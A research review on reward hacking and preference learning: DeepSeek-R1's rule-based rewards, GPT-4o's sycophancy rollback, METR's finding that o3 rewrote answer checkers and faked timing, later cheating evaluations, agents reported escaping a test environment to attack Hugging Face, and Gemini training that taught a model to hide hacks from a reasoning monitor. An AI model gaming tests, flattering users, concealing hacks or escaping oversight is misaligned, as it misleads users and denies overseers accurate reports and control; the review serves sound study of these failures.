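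### Agreement on harder work

Agreement between judges can fall as models improve, even on an easy task. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two of the researchers each judged the same 50 pairs of Reddit summaries and agreed on 60% of them, compared with 73% among OpenAI's researchers in 2020. On helpfulness, they agreed 80% of the time. With only 50 pairs, the figure for summaries could be off by more than 10 points. Still, Goyal and colleagues found something similar in 2022, when all three readers agreed that GPT-3's summary was best for fewer than 30% of articles. When both summaries are good, the choice depends mostly on taste, so a label provides less information about quality.

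On harder tasks, people can agree fairly well if they take enough time. The contractors who judged web-assisted answers rated how trustworthy the sources were and marked which claims the sources supported before making a choice. They agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, where a tie from one person and a clear choice from the other counted as half an agreement. When labelers compared model-written summaries of a novel they had read in full, they agreed nearly 80% of the time.

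*GDPval* (2025) extends this to professional work, such as preparing a profit-and-loss report for a music tour. Experts from the relevant occupation compared unlabeled pieces of work, some by people and some by models, and gave detailed reasons for their rankings. They agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

These rates are close to those for Reddit summaries, but the *GDPval* comparisons took much more work, averaging over an hour each. At that pace, one expert working full-time would need over 30 years to make as many comparisons as Stiennon and colleagues collected.

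AI judges are much faster, but the evidence that they can replace experts on such tasks is thin. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a small Google model judged whether an AI system's work was at least as good as an expert's. It agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 cases (72%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 84%. Three small AI judges from different companies agreed with one another 72 to 77% of the time, which may partly reflect shared mistakes.

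People can share mistakes too. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted wrong programs. Running the programs exposed these errors, which more agreement among the evaluators would not have done.

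## What frontier training and deployed systems show

Developers of frontier models now run tests on a model's code to train the model as well as to check its work. The test results become the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares human preferences, AI judges and automatic checks as sources of reward in current training.

"Reward hacking" is the usual name for earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend. Examples include a policy overoptimizing a learned reward model and an agent rewriting a test so that it always passes. No policy in the early experiments had access to the program that scored it, so those papers contain no evidence about rewritten tests.

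### From one reward to many

Verifiable rewards work best in math and programming, where a program can check the answer. Human preferences suit this kind of training less well because they are subjective, as Emma Jordan, a reinforcement learning researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, points out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*.

Flattery has no effect on a check of the final answer, but that check covers very little of the model's work. A model that guesses on multiple-choice questions with four options earns, on average, a quarter of the maximum reward, however poor its reasoning. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that rewarding only the final answer encourages guesses and invented reasoning.

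Most requests to an assistant have no answer key. For these, developers can use a reward model trained on preferences, or give an AI judge a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. A rubric for a medical question might include naming the symptoms that mean the patient should see a doctor. The judge scores each item, and the total becomes the reward.

People can read a rubric and correct it, which is hard to do with a reward model trained on thousands of choices. But a model still judges whether an answer meets each item. If an item asks for a source and the judge doesn't look it up, an invented source earns full marks. Wang, Tian and colleagues group rubric grading with learned reward models as evaluators that a policy can learn to manipulate.

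Preference training has become one part of a longer process. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. The company first trains a model to imitate good responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, with rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written rules for model behavior, and whether users like the answer. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists human preference data alongside example instructions and tool-use data, and mentions further reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving.

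Neither company says how much weight each ingredient gets. In the 2020 summarization work, one reward model and one penalty made up the whole reward, so the researchers knew what the policy was exploiting when quality fell. An outsider who sees a frontier model behave badly usually can't tell which reward was responsible, and the developer may not know either.

### Why DeepSeek limited learned rewards

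The Chinese company DeepSeek was unusually explicit about why it avoided learned rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. The team wrote that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on, because the policy may find shortcuts. This is the same claim about overoptimization that came from the early experiments, and it determined how DeepSeek designed a large training run.

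DeepSeek trained the first model, R1-Zero, without any example answers. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), its reward came entirely from fixed rules. One rule checked the answer or the result of running the code, and the other checked that the reasoning was between the right tags. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages, which neither rule penalized.

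The full R1 model went through four stages:

1. It imitated a set of carefully chosen worked solutions.
2. It trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, again with rule-based rewards.
3. It imitated about 800,000 examples, made up of the best answers from the previous stage's model and material on other subjects.
4. It trained by reinforcement learning on all kinds of requests, with both rule-based and learned rewards.

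BestHub's *How DeepSeek‑R1's Reinforcement Learning Earned a Nature Cover* reports that DeepSeek used learned rewards for usefulness and safety only in the final 400 training steps, to avoid reward hacking. The usefulness model scored only the summary at the end of each answer, so it did not influence the reasoning.

Using a learned reward for only 400 steps is a form of early stopping. In the simulations by Gao and colleagues, stopping early gave about the same quality as a KL penalty, so the choice has some experimental support. The survey gives a different explanation, that learned rewards were feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust. Both explanations fit a single successful run, and distinguishing them would require more runs with learned rewards added earlier or kept for longer.

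Other researchers would struggle to do those runs. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a review of attempts to reproduce the model, notes that DeepSeek did not disclose many of the necessary details, and that the best design for the reward system remained largely unexplored. DeepSeek's decision is good evidence that experienced developers take overoptimization seriously, but weaker evidence about when it would have begun.

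The team also acknowledged that its approach works only where reliable rewards exist, and hoped that someone would develop a more robust reward model for tasks where they are hard to build. Verifiable rewards let DeepSeek avoid the problem from the early papers when training on math and code, but left it unsolved for writing, advice and conversation.

### A weaker KL penalty

BestHub gives R1's KL coefficient as 0.001, a fiftieth of the 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used in their main runs. If training had raised the log probability of an answer by 100 nats, the penalty would subtract 5 points from the reward at 0.05 and 0.1 points at 0.001. A reward of 1 point for a correct answer would outweigh the smaller penalty but not the larger one.

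The comparison is rough because the two projects used different reward scales and algorithms. R1 used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The same coefficient can have a different effect in GRPO than in PPO.

A weak penalty makes sense when a program supplies the reward by comparing the model's answer with the known answer. This check is equally accurate however unusual the reasoning is, so there is much less need to keep the policy near familiar outputs. A strong penalty would also slow learning in a model that rarely writes long solutions, because the model has to change a great deal to start writing them.

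The penalty was also used to keep text coherent, which checking answers does not ensure. R1-Zero, for example, mixed languages in its output. DeepSeek dealt with this by adding stages of imitation and further training, which can make text readable without keeping the policy close to its original behavior.

Developers still use KL divergence as a warning sign. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that researchers watch it closely during training because a very large value can mean a bug or a broken model. The textbook also states that a stronger KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance from the starting policy, although measurements by Gao and colleagues suggest otherwise.

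R1's coefficient comes from one developer, so it doesn't show what frontier labs do in general. Even one company may use different coefficients, because the reasons to stay near the starting model differ between a run that relies on unit tests and one that relies on a learned judge. Even so, the 2020 setting is a poor default for training on checkable answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

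On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one exchange that the textbook reproduces, a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model encouraged the belief.

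By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer account on May 2, it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI thought that, together, these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

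A new reward can do this even when the primary reward has no fault. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.2 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favors honesty when the weight is 20% and flattery when it is 40%, with the switch at about 36%. A developer who raised the weight gradually might see little change before that point, although real training involves many answers and would usually shift more smoothly.

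OpenAI did not publish its weights, and its two accounts leave some doubt about how new its use of ratings was. In the earlier account, it said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to shape its models. In the later one, it called the reward based on that data an addition. The company may previously have used ratings only indirectly, for example to choose training data. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on the 2020 summarization experiments, understood this to be the first time ratings were used as an additional reward. In comments quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Lowe called including thumbs-up data at all risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

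Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update generally looked good, and people in a trial with a small share of users seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers and released it. Afterward, the company added sycophancy to its release tests and committed to blocking a launch over such problems even when the numbers look good.

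The textbook uses this episode as an example in its chapter on overoptimization, and the episode does resemble the 2020 results. Training pushed the model toward a measurable stand-in for quality, and the measurements improved while the model got worse in a way they did not capture. In other respects, the episode matches the 2020 curve poorly.

The 2020 curve came from a series of policies trained against one fixed reward model, whereas OpenAI described only two versions of GPT-4o, trained on different mixtures of rewards and data. Nobody outside the company knows how far either version had moved from its starting point, so there is no comparable curve and no evidence that quality had passed a peak. A bad weighting of the rewards could have produced the same flattery with very little optimization.

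People also reacted differently in the two cases. The labelers in 2020 disliked the over-optimized summaries, so better predictions of their choices would have exposed the problem. Even a perfect predictor of approval would have rewarded the flattering model in 2025, because the trial users liked it. The problem there was the gap between what people approve of in the moment and what is good for them, which Gao and colleagues had named as the main limitation of their simulations.

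The episode therefore fits the early claim about shortcuts better than the claim about a peak. Hired labelers in 2019 approved copied sentences, apparently because copying was easy to check. ChatGPT users rate answers about their own plans and beliefs, so they have a personal reason to approve of answers that agree with them. They also rate single answers, a method that Ziegler and colleagues had dropped in favor of comparisons.

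Finding out how much the ratings contributed would take a controlled experiment. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each looked beneficial by itself, so it could call its explanation only an early assessment. The company also chose what to publish. But its account is credible on the main point, since it had nothing obvious to gain by reporting that it had overruled its own expert testers.

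### A reward for playful language

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a much sillier habit to a reward. The company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4.

At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including one called Nerdy that had instructions to be playful. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins almost 80 times as often as other responses did.

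The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI compared answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same training task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words. The reward was designed to favor playful writing, and creature metaphors happened to score well, though nobody had intended to reward them.

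The goblin case matches the early experiments more closely than the GPT-4o update does, because OpenAI could identify the reward and measure its bias. Ziegler and colleagues had also rewarded a writing style and seen policies exploit features that the reward model overvalued. The goblin case confirms that policies amplify a reward's quirks at frontier scale. It does not confirm that quality rises and then falls, because OpenAI did not report a decline in overall quality.

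They also show that a habit learned from one reward can spread to other prompts and into a later model's training data, which experiments with one narrow task could not have revealed. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. The company then found many answers that mentioned them in the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, a later model that never had the Nerdy personality.

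OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered out training examples that contained the words. But training of GPT-5.5 had started before anyone found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction to its coding tool for that model to avoid mentioning goblins. Changing a reward doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it, as Wolf and colleagues also found in simulations.

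### Models that rewrite their tests

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI models, describes a different kind of failure. METR gave OpenAI's o3 and other models programming and AI research tasks and used a program to score the results, and some of the models tampered with the scoring.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer computed the correct result for comparison, and o3's code searched the computer's memory for that result and returned it. The code also disabled the step that let the scorer measure how long it took, so the program appeared almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 replaced the function that checked its answers with one that always reported success.

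In METR's tests, an early version of o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked at some point in every run. METR suggested that hacking was easier on RE-Bench because the model could read the entire scoring program, but those tasks were also harder and METR ran them with different software. Because the rate differs so much between the two sets of tasks, no single percentage describes how often a model reward hacks.

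The true rates may be higher. METR looked for suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench and used another AI model to flag suspicious runs on HCAST, then had people check the results. When it tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, it found five cases in total, but only two were caught by both methods. A search for high scores also misses every failed attempt.

METR tested whether the problem was a misunderstanding by adding instructions to one task. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3 began with a plan to hack. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results, which correspond to these counts:

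| Added instruction | Plans to hack, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

With so few runs, differences of two or three could easily be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to solving the problem. When METR showed o3 its plan for the graphics task and asked whether the plan matched the user's intention, o3 said no all ten times. The older policies that exploited reward models had no comparable ability to describe what their designers wanted.

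METR's tests gave o3 no reward, so its behavior there must have come from earlier training. METR inferred that similar shortcuts had earned reward during that training, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because METR had no access to the training runs. An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, provides more direct support. As Rogero describes it, the researchers fine-tuned o3 on statements about what users and developers want and what the grading program rewards, then tested it on cases where the two conflicted. The model strongly favored what the grader rewarded, and this tendency grew as its reinforcement learning progressed.

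### The record in 2026

Later evaluations found the same behavior in newer models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one task set. The software company Cursor had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

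In the most serious case, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks. They were apparently looking for answers to their test. According to Rogero, they had previously spent more than two months exploiting one of OpenAI's internal software systems. OpenAI discovered this after a crash, fixed the weaknesses the agents had used, and continued training. Within days, the agents found another way to use the same system.

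Recent reward hacking rates vary widely between developers. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which tested current models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reward hacked in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

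Some of the most capable models had the lowest rates, so greater ability doesn't necessarily bring more reward hacking. Rogero reaches a similar conclusion in a review of other tests. Cursor found more hacking among more capable models, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench showed the same trend, except among Claude models, while on SpecBench more capable models hacked less. Developers train their models differently, so comparisons between companies can't isolate the effect of capability. Experiments that vary only the size of the policy are better suited to this, but they have also given conflicting results.

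METR warned in 2025 that if obvious reward hacking disappeared, evaluators would have to look harder before concluding that developers had fixed it. A model that had learned to avoid the hacks that monitors catch would have a low measured rate even if it still used others. Gray Swan's results are useful because an outside company tested every model on the same scenarios, but 25 scenarios can cover only a small part of what such models do.

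### Why a judge and a test fail differently

Rogero's review describes an early robot hand that was supposed to grab a ball but learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that a human observer thought it had succeeded. The policy gamed its judge, and the person's mistaken approval became the reward. When o3 replaced the function that checked its answers, it didn't need to fool anyone, because the code that was supposed to assess its work no longer ran.

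The early findings were about judges. The overoptimization curves don't obviously apply when a model finds a bug in a scoring program, because a single change can then take the reward from zero to the maximum. More human comparisons or a larger reward model wouldn't fix the bug.

A developer who discovers a bug in a scoring program can fix it, and Rogero finds general agreement that tests that are harder to exploit reduce reward hacking. A judge model's bias toward confident or flattering answers is harder to remove because it is spread across everything the model has learned. But a policy usually has limited room to exploit a judge's errors, since the judge also tends to mark down very strange answers. An agent that gains control of a scoring program may be able to score well without attempting the task.

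Some cases fall between the two, such as a program that contains the expected outputs of its tests and prints them. It leaves the tests intact but exploits how few inputs they cover. Wen and colleagues gave a policy this kind of opportunity when they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. The early idea of an imperfect proxy applies well here, even though no learned reward model is involved.

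The two problems can also affect each other within one model. According to Rogero's summary of Anthropic's 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, models that learned to reward hack also became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

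One explanation is that preference training mostly changes behavior in the kinds of situations where people have given preferences. Christiano and colleagues had already found that a reward model fails on behavior missing from its labels. Anthropic's case is more worrying because a company that tested the model only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

Anthropic had more success with "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. A model that hacks is then following instructions, so the training is less likely to teach it to disobey. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why this works and that later work has found gaps in the method. Anthropic recommends it as one safeguard among several.

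Researchers are only beginning to measure such effects systematically. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, notes that discussion of why a trait becomes more common during training still relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and proposes a way to calculate how much each training pressure contributes. Until methods like this are in regular use, most explanations of what a frontier model learned from each reward will remain educated guesses.

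### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers can respond to a gamed test by detecting the hacks and penalizing them. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer and often describe a hack openly there, which makes detection easier. But training against a detector that reads this reasoning can teach the model to game the detector too.

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described a case from the company's own training in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally sensitive to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to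 36.4%.

If the number of hacks grew by the same 26% as the associated features, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while those the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. Its use of telltale words fell much more, by 61%, perhaps because it still described many hacks but with fewer of those words. A developer who tracked only those words would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half.

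This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, and the 26% figure counts signs of hacking, not confirmed cases. But Google's account, unlike OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, includes a similar run for comparison, in which the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the most likely reason the model mentioned hacking less and less in the first run, though with only one run of each kind, chance can't be ruled out.

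METR had warned of this result in 2025, and recommended using a detector to find flaws in the scoring program and then fixing them, without penalizing the model for what the detector reads. DeepSeek shows its usefulness model only the final summary of an answer, which similarly removes one reason for the policy to disguise its reasoning. The policy can still learn to write summaries that a judge rates too highly.

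## How findings about AI age and how to label them

METR's reward hacking figures for o3 date from 2025. In Gray Swan's tests in late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reward hacked in less than 1% of cases. The tests differ too much to show how far OpenAI's models improved, and both results may be correct. But quoting the 2025 figures in December 2026 as a fact about "AI models" would mislead readers.

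Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, distinguishes model age from claim currency. Model age is the time between the release of the newest model in a study and the appearance of the study. Claim currency is how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after models, tools and ways of using them have changed. In Iacono's example, "GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024" stays true, but "Large language models achieve 68%" may stop being true with the next release.

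### The models in published studies

Iacono collected 40 studies of generative AI that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review. But in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were already about 455 to 722 days old.

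In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the tested model families already had a public successor. Only three studies had clearly rerun some of their tests on a successor, and a fourth had added a newer model without presenting it as an update. Only seven identified a model precisely enough for a reader to know which version the researchers used.

Iacono picked the studies by hand to cover a wide range of subjects, so these counts don't estimate rates for the whole field. One person did all the coding, with an AI model's help, and produced the paper in two days. Every study included an OpenAI system, which may partly reflect how Iacono searched. The ages may be too low, because they are the ages of the newest model in each study, even where most of the analysis concerned an older one.

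Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *Frontier Lag*, an audit first posted in May 2026 and revised in September. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalog of research, and found 112,303 papers, of which 18,574 tested named language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and programming. For each paper, they compared the best model tested with the best one publicly available at the time of the tests. They scored models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and sets OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

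The median paper was 10.45 points behind the frontier, and this gap grew by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models a major version apart, differ by 7.9 points.

The existence of a gap is much more certain than its size. The 10.45-point figure is based on 12,668 papers, most of which don't report when the tests took place. Where they had no date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication. The median gap was 14.84 points if they assumed the day of publication, and 3.83 if they assumed a year before it. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the gap was 3.52 points. That smaller gap may partly reflect more careful model choice by researchers who report dates, but the headline figure could still be far too high.

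The audit's finding about wording depends less on such assumptions. About 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, not about the models tested. A language model classified the abstracts, and the team corrected the model's count using 231 papers that two people had also classified. Using only one person's labels would have given 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the person, so "about half" is a reasonable summary either way. The odds of such a conclusion rose 23% with each publication year. Gringras and Salahshoor had also expected papers with negative findings to use models further behind the frontier, but found no clear difference.

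The search found only about 60% of the relevant papers in the two subject areas the team checked. The audit also didn't rerun any tests, so it can't show how many conclusions would not hold for a newer model. The researchers caution that a finding isn't necessarily less accurate because the model tested was far behind the frontier.

Both audits cover studies of existing models, whereas the early preference-learning teams trained their own, but the wording problem is the same. Ziegler and colleagues showed that a few thousand comparisons could teach GPT-2 a style for continuing passages from books by about 24 tokens. Shortened to "A few thousand comparisons can teach a style", the finding sounds like a general fact about machine learning.

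### When the original model is gone

Companies often withdraw the models that researchers have tested. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched abstracts in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and looked up retirement dates for the 50 models mentioned most often. These models had 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of the mentions, the model had been retired by the time the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years, including 2.9% in which it had already been retired. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after it was retired.

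Once a company withdraws a model that only it can run, outsiders can't exactly repeat an experiment on that model, however well the paper describes it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, avoid this problem, but they made up only 12% of the mentions.

Wolfrath and colleagues read only abstracts, so they may have missed more exact model names in the papers themselves. They left out vague names such as "ChatGPT". Many of the retirements had not happened yet, and companies can change their schedules. But a company can also alter a model without changing its name, which would prevent an exact rerun without the study detecting it.

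The summarization work of 2020 is easier to repeat than much of the newer research, because OpenAI released its human comparisons and a trained 1.3B model. Huang and colleagues used both. The experiments on books and web-assisted answers are harder to repeat, since they started from GPT-3, which Wolfrath and colleagues list as retired in January 2024.

Models used as judges also get retired. The same list gives October 23, 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge their summaries, and Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to measure overoptimization in DPO. Once these models are retired, researchers could repeat either experiment with a newer judge to see whether the pattern returns, but they couldn't tell whether a different win rate came from the policies or from the judge.

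### How medicine keeps its conclusions current

Medicine has dealt with aging evidence for much longer than AI research has. Doctors rely on systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a question and often combine their results. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) followed 100 reviews of treatments, published between 1995 and 2005, and looked for signs that they needed updating, such as new evidence of harm, a main result that gained or lost statistical significance, or an effect whose size changed by at least half.

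Such a sign appeared for 57 of the reviews, after a median of 5.5 years. For 23% it appeared in less than two years, and for 7% it appeared before the review was published. The team made these judgments without specialists in each subject. Reviews may go out of date sooner in fields where papers are published at a high rate, for which *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites a median of just under three years.

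The 5.5 years and Iacono's 281 days measure different things, so they don't show that AI research ages seven times as fast. Shojania and colleagues measured the time until evidence challenged a conclusion, while Iacono counted days since a model's release, whether or not any conclusion had changed. To get a comparable figure for AI, researchers would have to retest a set of old claims on each new generation of models and record when each one failed. None of the three audits did this.

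One way medicine keeps findings current is the living systematic review, an idea from 2014. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that keeps watching for new studies and adds them to the review as they appear. Living guidelines work similarly and let a panel change one recommendation without rewriting the whole document.

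Living reviews are hard to keep up to date. Cochrane, an international organization that produces systematic reviews, published 25 on COVID-19. In *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025) found that by June 2023, 13 had never been updated and only four had been updated more than once. For 16 reviews of treatment and prevention, they counted 118 trials that the reviewers had already assessed and another 119 that might have qualified. In interviews, review authors blamed editorial delays, lost funding, the work of screening new studies and fading commitment as the pandemic went on.

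Some of those authors believed their conclusions were still correct and needed no update, but complained that they had no way to tell readers so. A reader who sees an old date on a review can't tell whether anyone has checked its conclusions recently.

*A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* (Ahmadzai, Newberry and colleagues, 2013) describes a less laborious system tried by a US government program. The researchers checked 24 reviews by briefly searching about ten journals, asking experts a few questions and looking at official safety alerts. They then rated each conclusion on a four-step scale from current to outdated. They defined in advance what would count as a reason for concern, such as a major trial with the opposite result or a clearly better new treatment.

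Of the 24 reviews, 17 were a low priority for updating, five a medium priority and two a high priority. Age was a poor guide to priority. The two high-priority reviews relied on searches 29 and 54 months old, but some low-priority reviews were as old as 33 months, and one medium-priority review was 62 months old. A rule that every review expires after three years would have missed one of the two high-priority reviews.

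### Why trends in small models can mislead

A claim can also fail for models much larger than those in the experiment. Most of the preference-learning evidence comes from policies with 10 billion parameters or fewer, so any statement about a frontier model extends a trend far beyond the data.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, explains one way this goes wrong. Canale assumes that the effort needed to bring a fault such as flattery down to an acceptable level follows a power law, a N^α, where N is the model's size and a and α are constants. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. If α is above 1, correcting the fault takes a growing share of a budget that increases in proportion to model size.

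Several faults together produce a sum of power laws, and a sum of this kind looks flatter among small models than among large ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has easy faults and hard faults, and that the hours needed to correct them are

B(N) = 10 N^0.5 + 0.1 N^1.5

where N is in billions of parameters.

| Size (billions) | Hours on easy faults | Hours on hard faults | Total | Local exponent |
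|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 31.6 | 3.2 | 34.8 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 320 | 3,160 | 3,480 | 1.41 |

The local exponent is the average of 0.5 and 1.5, weighted by each term's share of the total. Hard faults take 1% of the hours at 1 billion parameters, where they barely affect the trend, and 91% at a trillion. The term with the larger exponent always gains share as N grows, so the local exponent can only rise.

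A developer who measured the models at 1 and 10 billion parameters would find an exponent of 0.54 and conclude that larger models take relatively few hours to correct. The fitted line predicts about 410 hours for the trillion-parameter model, less than an eighth of the true figure. Measuring the same two sizes more carefully wouldn't reveal the error, because both measurements were accurate and a power law would fit them exactly. A third measurement at 100 billion parameters would reveal it, since the line predicts 120 hours there and the true figure is 200.

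In a pilot, Canale fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size (an exponent of −0.05), while the compute needed to correct risky stated preferences, such as a wish for power, grew with an exponent of 0.48. Excluding models below 7 billion parameters raised these exponents to 0.63 and 0.59, respectively, as expected from a sum of power laws, but the uncertainty ranges were wide. The exponent for correcting agreement with the user's stated views was 0.89, too uncertain to place above or below 1.

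Canale also planted a hidden behavior that a trigger phrase set off. When the training examples included the trigger, 256 or fewer were enough to remove the behavior at all five model sizes tested. When the examples didn't include the trigger, the behavior survived 4,096 of them at four of the five sizes.

The pilot also shows how easily one run can be mistaken for a trend. For agreeing with users, the only planned run at 72 billion parameters needed far more examples than the runs at 32 billion. Canale added two more runs, and both needed about as few examples as the smaller models.

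Canale makes no claim about which exponents apply to frontier models. The pilot used questions with two possible answers and trained only a small set of added weights. It counted only the computing used for training, not the work of finding faults.

The mathematics requires a sum of positive terms, which suits costs and counts of failures. It doesn't suit reward-model accuracy, which can't exceed 100% and levels off well below that when labelers disagree. Huang et al. and Liu et al. both found that each doubling in model size added less accuracy than the one before. A trend fitted to small reward models would therefore probably overestimate the accuracy of large ones, the opposite of the error in the example. Before extending any trend, it helps to ask what could bend the curve and in which direction.

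### Which claims age fast

Iacono proposes that the claims most likely to change with a new model are those about current ability, such as scores and rankings, and those about a deployed product's cost, speed and refusals. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, OpenAI's published score rose from 33.2% for GPT-4o to 74.9% for GPT-5, although the test setup also changed. Findings about causes of error vary more in how long they last, and findings about people and institutions often last longer. These categories are a suggestion and are not based on measurements of how long findings last.

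The early preference-learning claims can be sorted in much the same way, with proofs added:

| Kind of claim | Example | Likely pace | What could make it out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | People preferred the 6.7B policy's summaries about 70% of the time | Fast | Better models, references or judges |
| Ranking | Online training beats offline training | Fast | A new version of the losing method |
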